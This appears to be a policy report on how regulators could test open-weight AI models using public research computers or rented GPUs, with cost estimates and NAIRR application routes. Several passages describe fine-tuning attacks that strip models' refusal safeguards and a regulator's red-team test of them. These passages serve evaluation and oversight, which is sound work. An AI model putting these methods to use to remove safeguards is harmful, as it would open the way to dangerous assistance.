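# Public Computing and Open-Weight Models for Hands-On Work by AI Regulators

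## What working directly with a model involves

Working directly with an AI model means running, changing or attacking it oneself. Officials who write and enforce rules for AI rarely do this; they read developers' reports and outside experts' advice. They could now do the work themselves, at least in principle, because governments have paid for public research computers, such as those behind the US National AI Research Resource pilot and the UK AI Research Resource, and AI companies have released open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter.

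Suppose a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice plans to let the public download its next model. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter, available in English at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer's safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help) to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter's examples of such pressure include a fine-tuning attack, in which someone trains the model a little further to undo its safeguards. Before putting the model on the market, the developer must send a report justifying why its risks are acceptable to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. If the report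 claims that the model will still refuse dangerous requests after fine-tuning, an official there has to decide whether to believe it. A mistake is hard to correct because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Claims of this kind have a poor record. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its authors tried. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed the field and found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when a different team attacks them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21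 open models, including one hardened with the 2024 method. Every model gave way to at least one attack that left most of its general ability intact. Often the official would have no claim to check. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release.

Once the model is public, the official could test the claim. Before then, an earlier open model with the same safeguards might serve. The official first gives the model a fixed list of requests it should refuse and counts how many it refuses. The official then fine-tunes a copy on examples chosen to weaken the refusals, gives it the same requests and counts again. The copy also has to take an ordinary test of knowledge or reasoning, because a model that answers everything with nonsense no longer refuses but is also useless. All this has to be repeated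 with other settings, which is tedious, because a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against a slightly different one.

### The basic terms

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, according to a 2024 report on open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

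A developer sets most of the weights in pre-training, the first and largest stage, when the model learns to predict text from a collection that can run to trillions of word fragments. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as chemistry questions with good answers. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a growing body of experiments in which refusals taught this way were shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone with the weights. Inference is running a trained model to get answers, which does not change the weights. Red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find where its safeguards fail. It may involve only cunning questions, or changing the weights, as in the official's test.

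All of this runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and operators of public computers ration GPU time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one processor in use for one hour, so a job that uses eight processors for three hours takes 24 GPU-hours. The official's test needs only a tiny fraction of the GPU-hours that pre-training takes.

### Degrees of openness

A closed model stays on its developer's computers. The user types into a web page or has a program send requests through an application programming interface (API). This is enough for plenty of testing, but the developer controls the conditions. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a team that tried to measure ChatGPT's mathematical ability through its web page. The team could not find out exactly which version it was testing or adjust the randomness of the answers. Developers also retire old versions,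 after which nobody can repeat a test on them. These limits matter more to a regulator that may have to defend its findings in court than to most other testers.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. In June 2025, OpenAI's service, which Miller and colleagues judged more adaptable than its rivals, accepted up to 512 megabytes of training data unless the customer asked for more. It offered three training methods and a few settings. Customers received three measures of training progress but could not inspect the model's internals.

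Downloading the weights removes those limits. NTIA lists three consequences of a public release:

- Users can customise the model in ways its developer never planned.
- The developer loses both control over the model and sight of what people do with it.
- Users can run the model on their own machines without sharing data with the developer.

NTIA has hospitals and banks in mind for the last of these, but it would also suit a regulator, because the developer cannot see which weaknesses the regulator is testing. However, the regulator gets less than the full product. Developers of closed models add filters that screen requests and answers, and Casper and colleagues note that anyone who downloads a model can switch such filters off. A test on downloaded weights therefore measures only the safeguards trained into the model.

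Access to a model's weights still leaves much about its training hidden. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects to calling models "open source" when their developers withhold the training data or code, because nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without them. A few developers do release them. Miller and colleagues mention BLOOM and OLMo, whose training data is public and documented, so a researcher can trace a bias or weakness back to the text that may have caused it. An official who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, and not only whether its safeguards hold, would need a model like these.

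Developers can also stop partway. They may give weights to vetted researchers only, or widen access in stages while they watch for trouble.

### How researchers use open models

The best evidence on what people do with model weights comes from the CSET study by Miller and colleagues. They chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama-3 (2024), and for each one collected up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They read the resulting papers, about 550 in all, and kept 258 that showed signs of having required the weights. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3, of which 129 had used one of them. From the two sets they derived eight kinds of use.

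| Use | What the researcher does | Share of the 258 open-model papers | Are weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Sends inputs and studies the outputs | Not counted | No |
| Fine-tuning | Adapts the model to a task or subject with a small set of examples | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Studies the weights and the model's internal workings | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression | Shrinks the model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | Yes |
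| Modification | Makes other changes, for instance to single layers of the network | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pre-training | Widens the model's general knowledge with a large body of text | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Merges models, or joins a text model to an image model | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how models run on different machines | 1% | Yes |

Many papers involved several uses, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Five uses are possible only with the weights. Fine-tuning and examination mostly need them too, because closed services offer only very restricted versions of both. Prompting does not require the weights, and all 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 involved it. None of those papers involved fine-tuning, and Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight that involved fine-tuning an older closed model through OpenAI's service.

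The classification into five, two and one depends on what companies chose to sell at the time. Miller and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service as their standard for comparison, and while they worked, OpenAI added training methods and halved the amount of data a customer could upload. Developers could offer far more through an API, but worries about trade secrets and revenue give them little reason to. The shares also don't measure how popular prompting is among people who use open models, because the study left out papers that only prompted them.

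Miller and colleagues describe an experiment similar to the official's test. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, using OpenAI's service for the latter. The closed model's refusals weakened after training on a handful of hostile examples and also, unintentionally, after training on more than 50,000 harmless ones. So a closed service can be enough for this kind of test if the developer sells fine-tuning, accepts the data and offers a suitable training method. An official who has the model's weights can try other methods without anyone's permission.

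It is unclear how far these findings apply to government. The study covers only published research, and 87% of the open-model papers had at least one author at a university or other educational body. Miller and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about organisations that do not publish, and hope later work will look at government agencies.

### Regulators, AI institutes and research funders

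Discussions of what "government" can do with AI models tend to treat bodies with different jobs as if they were the same. A regulator, such as the European AI Office or Ofcom, the UK's regulator for communications and online safety, has legal power to make or enforce rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission starts enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including through requests for information, access to models and recalls.

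AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test and study models but have no enforcement powers.

A research funder pays for computers and projects but leaves the experiments to others, so its own staff do not need to work with a model. The US National Science Foundation had this role in the 2024 work on tamper-resistant safeguards. Some of that work ran on Delta, a computer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, under an allocation (a grant of computer time) from a programme that the Foundation supports.

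Even specialists blur the line between bodies that assess AI systems and bodies that regulate their use. Özcan and colleagues place AI safety institutes in the first group, separate from public regulators, but later name the EU AI Office, alongside the UK institute, as an example of "dedicated AI institutes".

The confusion matters because most of the documented hands-on work in government comes from institutes. The review by Casper and colleagues is typical, with four of its 22 authors listing the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation and none listing a regulator. Scientists at an institute can fine-tune and attack models, which is well established, but this is little evidence of whether a case officer at a regulator could do so, or would decide cases better after trying.

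### First-hand experience or hired expertise

The argument for first-hand experience is that small details of a test can change what its results mean. Casper and colleagues give the defenders' claims in training examples and the attackers' results in training steps. A single step often uses many examples, so the gap between the two figures may be much smaller than it looks. Hossain and colleagues, citing the same review, give both figures in steps. Someone who has set up a fine-tuning run has had to choose how many examples go into each step, so they would probably notice the discrepancy. Without that experience, they might repeat the larger gap in a briefing. Practice should also help regulators decide what to ask the developer, such as who ran the attacks, how many settings they tried and whether the model still worked afterwards. Özcan and colleagues support the general aim with their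 call for "institutional literacy", and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government build the capacity to monitor open models and to act as they grow more capable. But regulators might be able to develop that literacy and capacity without hands-on practice.

One objection is that a regulator can hire people who already have the skill, or commission a test from them. Under the EU's Code, developers who sign are generally to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. In the expert survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. Specialists would probably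 also do the job better. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each attack on each model to find the most damaging settings, whereas an official who tries once and fails to break a safeguard may wrongly conclude that the developer was right. Someone inside the regulator still has to write the contractor's brief and recognise a weak test, and the disagreement is largely about whether that takes practice with models or only good advice.

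## What the experiments cost in memory, GPU-hours and money

Fine-tuning a small open model can take 20 minutes on a rented chip and cost less than two dollars, while pre-training a strong one takes weeks on a thousand chips and costs millions. To estimate an experiment's cost, a regulator needs to know the size of the model, the amount of text, and the memory, speed and hourly price of the chip.

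### Memory

The model first has to fit into the chip's memory. Developers give a model's size in parameters, and a parameter is a single weight, so "70B" in a model's name means 70 billion weights. For inference, the sum is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB of memory for its weights. Most of the prices below are for NVIDIA's H100 chip, which has 80 GB in its SXM server version, so the model needs two. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts the total to 35 GB, which fits on one. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) used a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B. Rounding can change a model's answers, so a regulator that finds something important in a 4-bit copy should repeat the test on the original weights.

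Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text the model has processed so far. In Llama 3.1 70B, these take about a third of a megabyte per token (a word or a fragment of one). Two H100s have 20 GB left after loading the 16-bit weights. That is enough for about 60,000 tokens across all conversations running at once, which is plenty for short questions but too little for a dozen agents reading long documents.

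An open model with one trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter. Thirteen H100s would hold the weights and almost nothing else. Cloud companies usually rent these chips in machines of up to eight, so the model needs two full machines. It also fits in one machine with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, which have 180 GB each. Many models of this size use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computation but not the memory needed, because the next token may require different parameters.

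Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With Adam, the usual optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight), full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter. *ZeRO* (2019) breaks this down into 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 12 for the optimiser's records, which include a more precise copy of the weight. This is why researchers could not train the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on a 32 GB chip with standard software, although its weights took only 3 GB. Engineers get round this by dividing the load among several chips. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes a version that divides the weights, gradients and optimiser records. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB, so two H100s using this method would carry 64 GB each.

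LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, so only those need gradients and optimiser records. If the added weights amount to 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model, they take about 1.3 GB, including their gradients and optimiser records, on top of 16 GB for the fixed weights. Storing the fixed weights in 4 bits cuts the total to about 5 GB, which a good desktop graphics card can hold.

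| Task, before working memory | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference at 16 bits | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Inference at 4 bits | 4 GB | 35 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA, fixed weights at 16 bits | 17 GB | 151 GB |
| LoRA, fixed weights at 4 bits | 5 GB | 46 GB |

### GPU-hours

The standard estimate of training work comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

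operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

*CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains the 6. For each token, the model multiplies by every weight and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find the gradients, which takes about four more. Inference needs only the first two. LoRA skips most of the gradients for the fixed weights and needs about four operations in total, so it saves about a third of the computing time. In the 8-billion-parameter example, it saves almost nine-tenths of the memory.

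GPU-hours are the total number of operations divided by the chip's real speed in operations per second, and then by 3,600. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 in the 16-bit format common in training, but that figure applies only when half the numbers are zero. For ordinary work the maximum is about 990 trillion. Chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other. A chip running at 40% of that ordinary maximum, known as 40% utilisation, does about 400 trillion operations a second.

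Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or 480,000 trillion, operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, one H100 would finish in 20 minutes, but full fine-tuning doesn't fit in its memory. The official would have to use LoRA or split the job across two chips, which would finish in about ten minutes.

Pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 250 times as many operations and about 83 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs would need a little over ten hours.

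Reported runs suggest that 40% utilisation is optimistic for a team without specialist engineers. In *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, a 1-billion-parameter model took 233 GPU-hours to train on 32 billion tokens, using chips of the H100's generation. The formula gives 133 GPU-hours, so utilisation was about 23%. The researchers used the default code without special optimisation. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached about 32%. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports enough detail to calculate a utilisation of about 30% for a far larger run, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives a higher figure, 48%, for BLOOM. At the speed of the smaller *LinMix* model, the 83 GPU-hours above would become about 146.

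Long texts add work that the formula leaves out, because the model compares each token with those before it. According to the derivation in *CWM*, this extra work per token grows with the length of the text. For a typical 8-billion-parameter design, it adds about 13% with texts of 8,000 tokens and more than triples the total with texts of 130,000 tokens. Training time also depends on the model's design. *LinMix* trained two kinds of small model with the same number of parameters on the same text, and one took 1.5 times as long as the other.

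The safest way to estimate computing needs is to time a short run and scale up. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, recommend this to researchers applying for time on US public machines, and tell them to "show your math". One of their examples of a weak application is a request for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, justified by earlier experiments of 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours. One of the applications they label excellent lists a monthly bill of $1,335, although its own figures come to $1,375.

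### What the cloud charges

Rental prices for the same chip vary by a factor of three or more. In October 2026, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed the H100 SXM at $3.99 an hour per chip in an eight-chip machine and $4.29 an hour for a single chip, before tax. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs that was updated the same month, lists the large cloud companies' rates.

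| Provider and product | Price per H100-hour | Example pre-training run (83 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda, eight-chip machine | $3.99 | $330 |
| AWS, prepaid block of time | $5.97 | $500 |
| AWS, on demand | $6.88 | $570 |
| Google, eight-chip machine on demand | $11.06 | $920 |
| Azure, eight-chip machine on demand | $12.29 | $1,020 |

Individual owners rent out chips for less than Lambda does, but a regulator may not want to put its work on a stranger's computer. Government customers may also pay slightly more. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a premium of about 4% for B200 chips in GovCloud, the company's separate service for US government work.

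These prices can change within months. In August AWS charged $5.19 for a prepaid H100-hour in the US and $4.72 in London, and by October IntuitionLabs found a price of $5.97 in both places. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It also reported that on-demand chips of every type had sold out, so a regulator with the money might still have had to wait.

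At Lambda's rates, the 20-minute fine-tuning run costs about $1.40. A realistic session, which includes downloading the model and fixing errors, might take four hours on one chip and cost $17. Hossain and colleagues gave each attack on a model 40 runs. At 20 minutes each, that many runs would take about 13 GPU-hours and cost $57.

The cost of inference depends on how long the model occupies the chips. The 70-billion-parameter model costs $8.38 an hour to run at 16 bits and $4.29 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also fits on an A6000, an older 48 GB chip that Lambda rents for $1.09 an hour. To generate each token with the 4-bit model, an H100 has to read all 35 GB of weights, which it can do at most 96 times a second at the memory speed NVIDIA lists. Generating 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, one after another, would therefore take about an hour and a half and cost about $6. Generating many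 answers at once would be much faster, because each reading of the weights would produce a token for every answer in the batch.

The trillion-parameter model costs about $54 an hour to run on eight B200s. Two linked machines of H100s are a worse choice because the minimum bill is about $33,000. Lambda rents sixteen linked H100s as a cluster, at $6.16 per chip per hour for at least two weeks.

### Renting or buying

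*$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what university researchers can afford to train, puts the price of an eight-H100 server at about $250,000. That is within the range of $200,000 to $320,000 given in GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026). GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, recommends renting for most organisations and buying only for those that use more than 10,000 GPU-hours a month for several years. An eight-chip server can supply only about 5,800 GPU-hours a month, so under that rule an organisation that needs just one server should always rent.

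The real threshold is lower, since the server would have to be busy only about 18% of the time over a five-year life to match the cost of renting. At Lambda's price, $250,000 pays for about 63,000 GPU-hours, or almost 11 months of eight chips running day and night. At the other extreme, *$100K or 100 Days* assumes that a machine with four H100s runs for five years, and puts one pre-training run of a 1-billion-parameter model on it at $600. Renting four chips for the eight or nine days the run takes would cost more than $3,000.

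Electricity adds little to these costs. Eight H100s draw at most 5.6 kilowatts, or about $1.10 an hour at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, although the rest of the server and the cooling add to that. The larger costs are a suitable room and someone to maintain the machine. A regulator that ran the forty-trial test every week would use about 700 GPU-hours a year, and the server pays for itself at about 12,500. To justify buying one, the regulator would need several teams to share it or a reason other than saving money.

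A workstation is easier to justify. In 2024 an A6000 cost $4,800 and a desktop computer to hold it $1,000, according to *$100K or 100 Days*. Prices have probably risen since then; SemiAnalysis reports sharp increases for memory. Even the 2024 price would cover about 5,300 hours of A6000 rental, or three years of eight-hour working days. The workstation saves little money, but it is always available and staff don't have to worry about hourly charges while they learn. A workstation with an H100 costs far more. The card alone cost $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026).

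Cheap chips can also handle substantial training runs if there is enough time. *Puro-2B* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s, which are gaming cards. The run took about 22,500 GPU-hours, which the paper priced at $6,891 using a local rate of about 31 cents per GPU-hour. A single machine with eight of these cards would need almost four months.

### What GPU-hours leave out

The price of one successful run underestimates the cost of a project, because people rarely succeed at the first attempt. The *LinMix* project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, 50% more than the 34,000 behind its published results. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use in model development, found a wider gap, with experiments and failed runs taking 68.5% of the computing for pre-training and an even larger share for the later stages. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the project's energy.

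Those teams were searching for the best way to build a new model. A regulator that follows a published recipe has less to search for, but its staff will make beginners' mistakes, so tripling the estimate seems sensible. Many of the mistakes should use little GPU time. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which examined the development of the speech model Moshi, counted 1,472 failed runs, of which only four used more than a year of GPU time.

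Hardware failures hardly matter at this scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run of 83 GPU-hours would probably finish uninterrupted. A job on a thousand GPUs would be interrupted every two days, so the team would need people who can restart it.

Staff time will usually cost more than GPU time. If an engineer costs an employer $100 an hour, one week of work costs as much as 1,000 GPU-hours at Lambda's rate. Published budgets often leave out staff time. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model for Tamil, reports spending about $13,900 on computing and paid services for two models, mostly from grants and free credits. It states that this figure excludes the team's time, their electricity and two small computers they already owned.

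Storage costs little for small projects, but the cost grows when staff keep every version of a model. Each fully fine-tuned copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, so forty copies take 640 GB. With LoRA, staff can save only the added weights, about 160 MB per run. Lambda's single-H100 machine comes with 2.75 TiB of disk space, enough for either, but the team needs other storage for the results after it returns the machine.

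Agent tests are harder to budget for because at each step the model reads the record of everything the agent has done so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, ten steps mean reading 110,000 tokens in total, and a hundred steps mean about 10 million. At $5 per million tokens, a price from one of Michael and Middelkoop's examples, the bill rises from 55 cents to about $50. Services can reduce this increase by storing what the model has already read and charging less for it. A low limit on steps also saves money but can distort the result. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes the measured capability.

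The choice of model affects cost as much as the number of steps does. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models through paid services for a total of $675, ranging from $8 for the cheapest model to $339 for the most expensive. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), 34 agent runs cost $449 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $71 with its smaller Haiku 5.5. In the same paper, exploratory runs cost about $4,500 before a search on the brain's visual cortex that itself cost $539.

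### Which experiments a team can afford

The table uses Lambda's prices and covers computing for one successful attempt, before the threefold allowance. It sets the limit of a team's ordinary budget at $10,000 per project, including that allowance. The last two experiments also need many linked chips for long periods, so a national machine is the more realistic choice.

| Experiment | Hardware | GPU-hours | Price | Who can afford it |
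|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | One H100 with LoRA, two without | 0.3 | $1.40 | Ordinary budget |
| Repeat that run forty times | One H100 | 13 | $57 | Ordinary budget |
| Question a 70-billion-parameter model for eight hours at 4 bits | One H100 | 8 | $34 | Ordinary budget |
| The same at 16 bits | Two H100s | 16 | $67 | Ordinary budget |
| Question a trillion-parameter model for eight hours at 8 bits | Eight B200s | 64 | $430 | Ordinary budget |
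| Run a leading closed model as an agent 34 times | None (paid service) | None | $449 | Ordinary budget |
| Pre-train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | Eight H100s | 83 to 146 | $330 to $580 | Ordinary budget |
| Pre-train a 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens | Eight H100s for nine days | 1,700 | $6,800 | Special funding or a public machine |
| Carry out a research project the size of *LinMix* | Up to 32 linked chips | 51,000 | About $200,000 | National machine |
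| Train a 32-billion-parameter model like Olmo 3 | 1,024 H100s for 56 days | 1.4 million | $7.6 million, or $2.75 million at the $2 an hour *Olmo 3* assumes | National machine |

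## Access to the US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives researchers and teachers in the United States free use of computers, models, data and software that federal agencies, universities and companies supply. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in January 2024. According to NSF, the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners by September 2026.

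On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years. The centre will support users and build a single national portal. GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reports that the centre will spend its first two years on the portal and a framework for running the service, so applicants will probably keep using the pilot's current routes for now.

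Congress has not made NAIRR permanent, and MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* still described it in September as a pilot without permanent status. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced the bill earlier in 2026, but FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* notes that its supporters had yet to get it passed. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads the House version, is also promoting a wider package of AI bills covering federal research funding. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September and that Obernolte thought a combined bill could come to a vote in December. It is unclear whether that bill would include NAIRR.

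Without a law, NAIRR depends on NSF's budget and on the support of each administration, which it has had so far. The pilot began under an executive order from President Biden and kept running after President Trump revoked the order. *Two Years In*, an account by OpenMined, one of the private partners, notes that Trump's AI Action Plan calls for expanding it. An agency can reasonably plan a one-year project using NAIRR, but a permanent testing programme would need a fallback.

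### Applying from a federal agency

ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's online copy of the pilot's call for proposals, lists federal, state, local and tribal agencies as eligible to apply. Universities, non-profits, federally funded research centres, and startups and small businesses with federal grants are eligible too. All users must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, which excludes Ofcom and the European AI Office. Only a few resources require US citizenship. The call dates from May 2024 and warns that individual resources may have their own eligibility rules, so an agency should check that the call is still current and read the rules for the resource it wants before writing a proposal.

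Suppose three people at a federal consumer regulator want to know how well the safeguards of 20 small open models survive ten kinds of fine-tuning attack. If each attack on each model takes 40 runs of 20 minutes, they need about 2,700 H100-hours, or 8,000 if they triple the total to allow for mistakes. The 8,000 hours would cost about $34,000 at Lambda's price for a single chip. That is well above the $10,000 limit assumed earlier for an ordinary project budget, so a free allocation is worth some effort to get.

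Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, set out four routes.

| Route | Purpose | Application | Decision | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Trying out one resource and timing test runs | Online form and an optional page of text | Within two weeks | Up to three months |
| Research | A full project | Three pages, plus CVs and references | Within three months | Up to 12 months |
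| Classroom | University courses and short-form training | Three pages, plus CVs and references | Similar to research | Up to 12 months |
| Deep Partnership | Close collaboration with a particular provider, often a company | Similar to research | Varies | Varies |

The consumer regulator's team should begin with a start-up allocation, because reviewers of a full proposal expect an estimate based on real test runs. Forty runs of one attack on one model would show whether 20 minutes per run is realistic. A small allocation can also produce results. A group at Cornell University used one for KnotGym, a virtual environment that tests how well AI systems tie and untie knots, and presented the work at a leading AI conference.

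The three-page research proposal comes next. Dahan and colleagues suggest spending a little over a page on the scientific goal, including a timetable and a plan for publishing the results, and about a page on the computing and storage the project needs. The rest covers technical support, any restrictions on code or data, and each team member's name, role and experience. They warn applicants not to write it like a grant application, because reviewers want to know whether the team can use the machine well.

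At least two reviewers read each proposal, in a cycle that starts around the 15th of every month. They consider:

- whether the project fits the pilot's research themes
- whether the team is ready to start and likely to make progress soon
- whether the method is feasible
- whether the project needs the pilot's resources
- what relevant knowledge and experience the team has
- whether the estimate is well justified

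A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines, and can cut a project's hours or move it to different hardware. The Argonne copy of the call says applicants will learn the outcome by the end of the month in which they submit their proposal, but Dahan and colleagues tell them to expect an award notice within three months, perhaps because the matching takes extra time. Setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. If the team spends a month on its test runs and every other step takes as long as allowed, it will start the main study a little over five months after its first application. It must then submit brief progress reports and a final report.

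An agency that mainly wants to train its staff could consider the classroom route, which accepts short-form training as well as degree courses but requires all teachers and learners to be in the United States. It is unclear whether a course for an agency's own staff would qualify, so running one jointly with a university may be safer. The sample request in the slides is for 150 students, each needing 20 GPU-hours for a final project. At that rate, a course for 20 officials would take 400 GPU-hours, worth about $1,700 at Lambda's price. The saving may not justify the paperwork, especially as the pilot expects the instructor or a teaching assistant to handle most of the students' technical problems.

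### The machines and services on offer

Most of the pilot's computers belong to federally supported university centres. The January 2026 list includes the following NVIDIA chips. Grace Hopper, in the first row, combines an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor.

| Chip | Number | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or Grace Hopper | 1,360 | TACC Vista (608), NCSA DeltaAI (456), SDSC Expanse AI (136), PSC Bridges-2 (80), Purdue Anvil AI (80) |
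| A100 | At least 904 | NCSA Delta (400), Indiana Jetstream2 (360), Purdue Anvil (64), TACC Lonestar6 (48), PATh (32 or more) |
| A40 | 400 | NCSA Delta |
| V100 | 472 | PSC Bridges-2 (264), SDSC Expanse (208) |
| RTX 5000 | 360 | TACC Frontera |

The age of the chips affects how much time to request. In one of the applications that Michael and Middelkoop label excellent, the applicants had found an H100 roughly twice as fast as an A100. At that ratio, the consumer regulator's 8,000 hours would become 16,000 on Delta's A100s. The same applicants ruled out older chips for models that use flash attention, a common technique for comparing each token with earlier ones more quickly. The pilot also offers less familiar hardware, such as Cerebras systems and Intel's Gaudi chips, but a team of beginners should avoid it because most published recipes for fine-tuning assume NVIDIA chips.

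Private partners add cloud time, software and access to closed models. Three of the cloud partners, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, were on pause in September 2025 and still on pause in January 2026, when Microsoft Azure, Voltage Park, and IBM and its partners remained available. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* puts the company's contribution at one million H100-hours, which would cost about $4 million at Lambda's rate. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that provide access to models. A test that depends on a gift from the developer is easy to criticise, and a Deep Partnership with the developer would be even harder to defend, so a regulator that may one day investigate either company would do better to pay for its own access.

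During the pilot's first year, applicants asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. All the NVIDIA chips in the table, running continuously, would supply about 31 million a year, and the pilot shares them with other users. ACCESS, an older NSF programme, allocates time on some of the same machines. It doesn't require prior funding, so it is worth trying if the pilot rejects a project.

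NSF does not expect to match the largest companies. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports that Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, said in January 2026 that some capabilities would be "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of". NSF wants many researchers to have access one level below that, close enough to the top that an idea tested there can later move to a bigger machine.

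One level down is plenty for most of what a regulator might want to do. The 16-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model needs two H100s, and even Bridges-2 has 80. One of the applications labelled excellent is for 50,000 GPU-hours plus time on Gaudi chips, so a project the size of *LinMix* is within the range of normal requests. Pre-training a strong model takes far more computing. The Olmo 3 run would occupy every GPU on Vista for about three months, and Vista has more chips of the H100's generation than any other machine in the table.

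### Enforcement and confidential work

A regulator can use the pilot for general research, but the rules make it poorly suited to building a case against a company. Every project must share its results openly, and its proposal must explain how. Investigators usually keep evidence confidential until they bring a case, and they may never be free to publish what a developer has told them. A regulator would therefore face this conflict when it applied.

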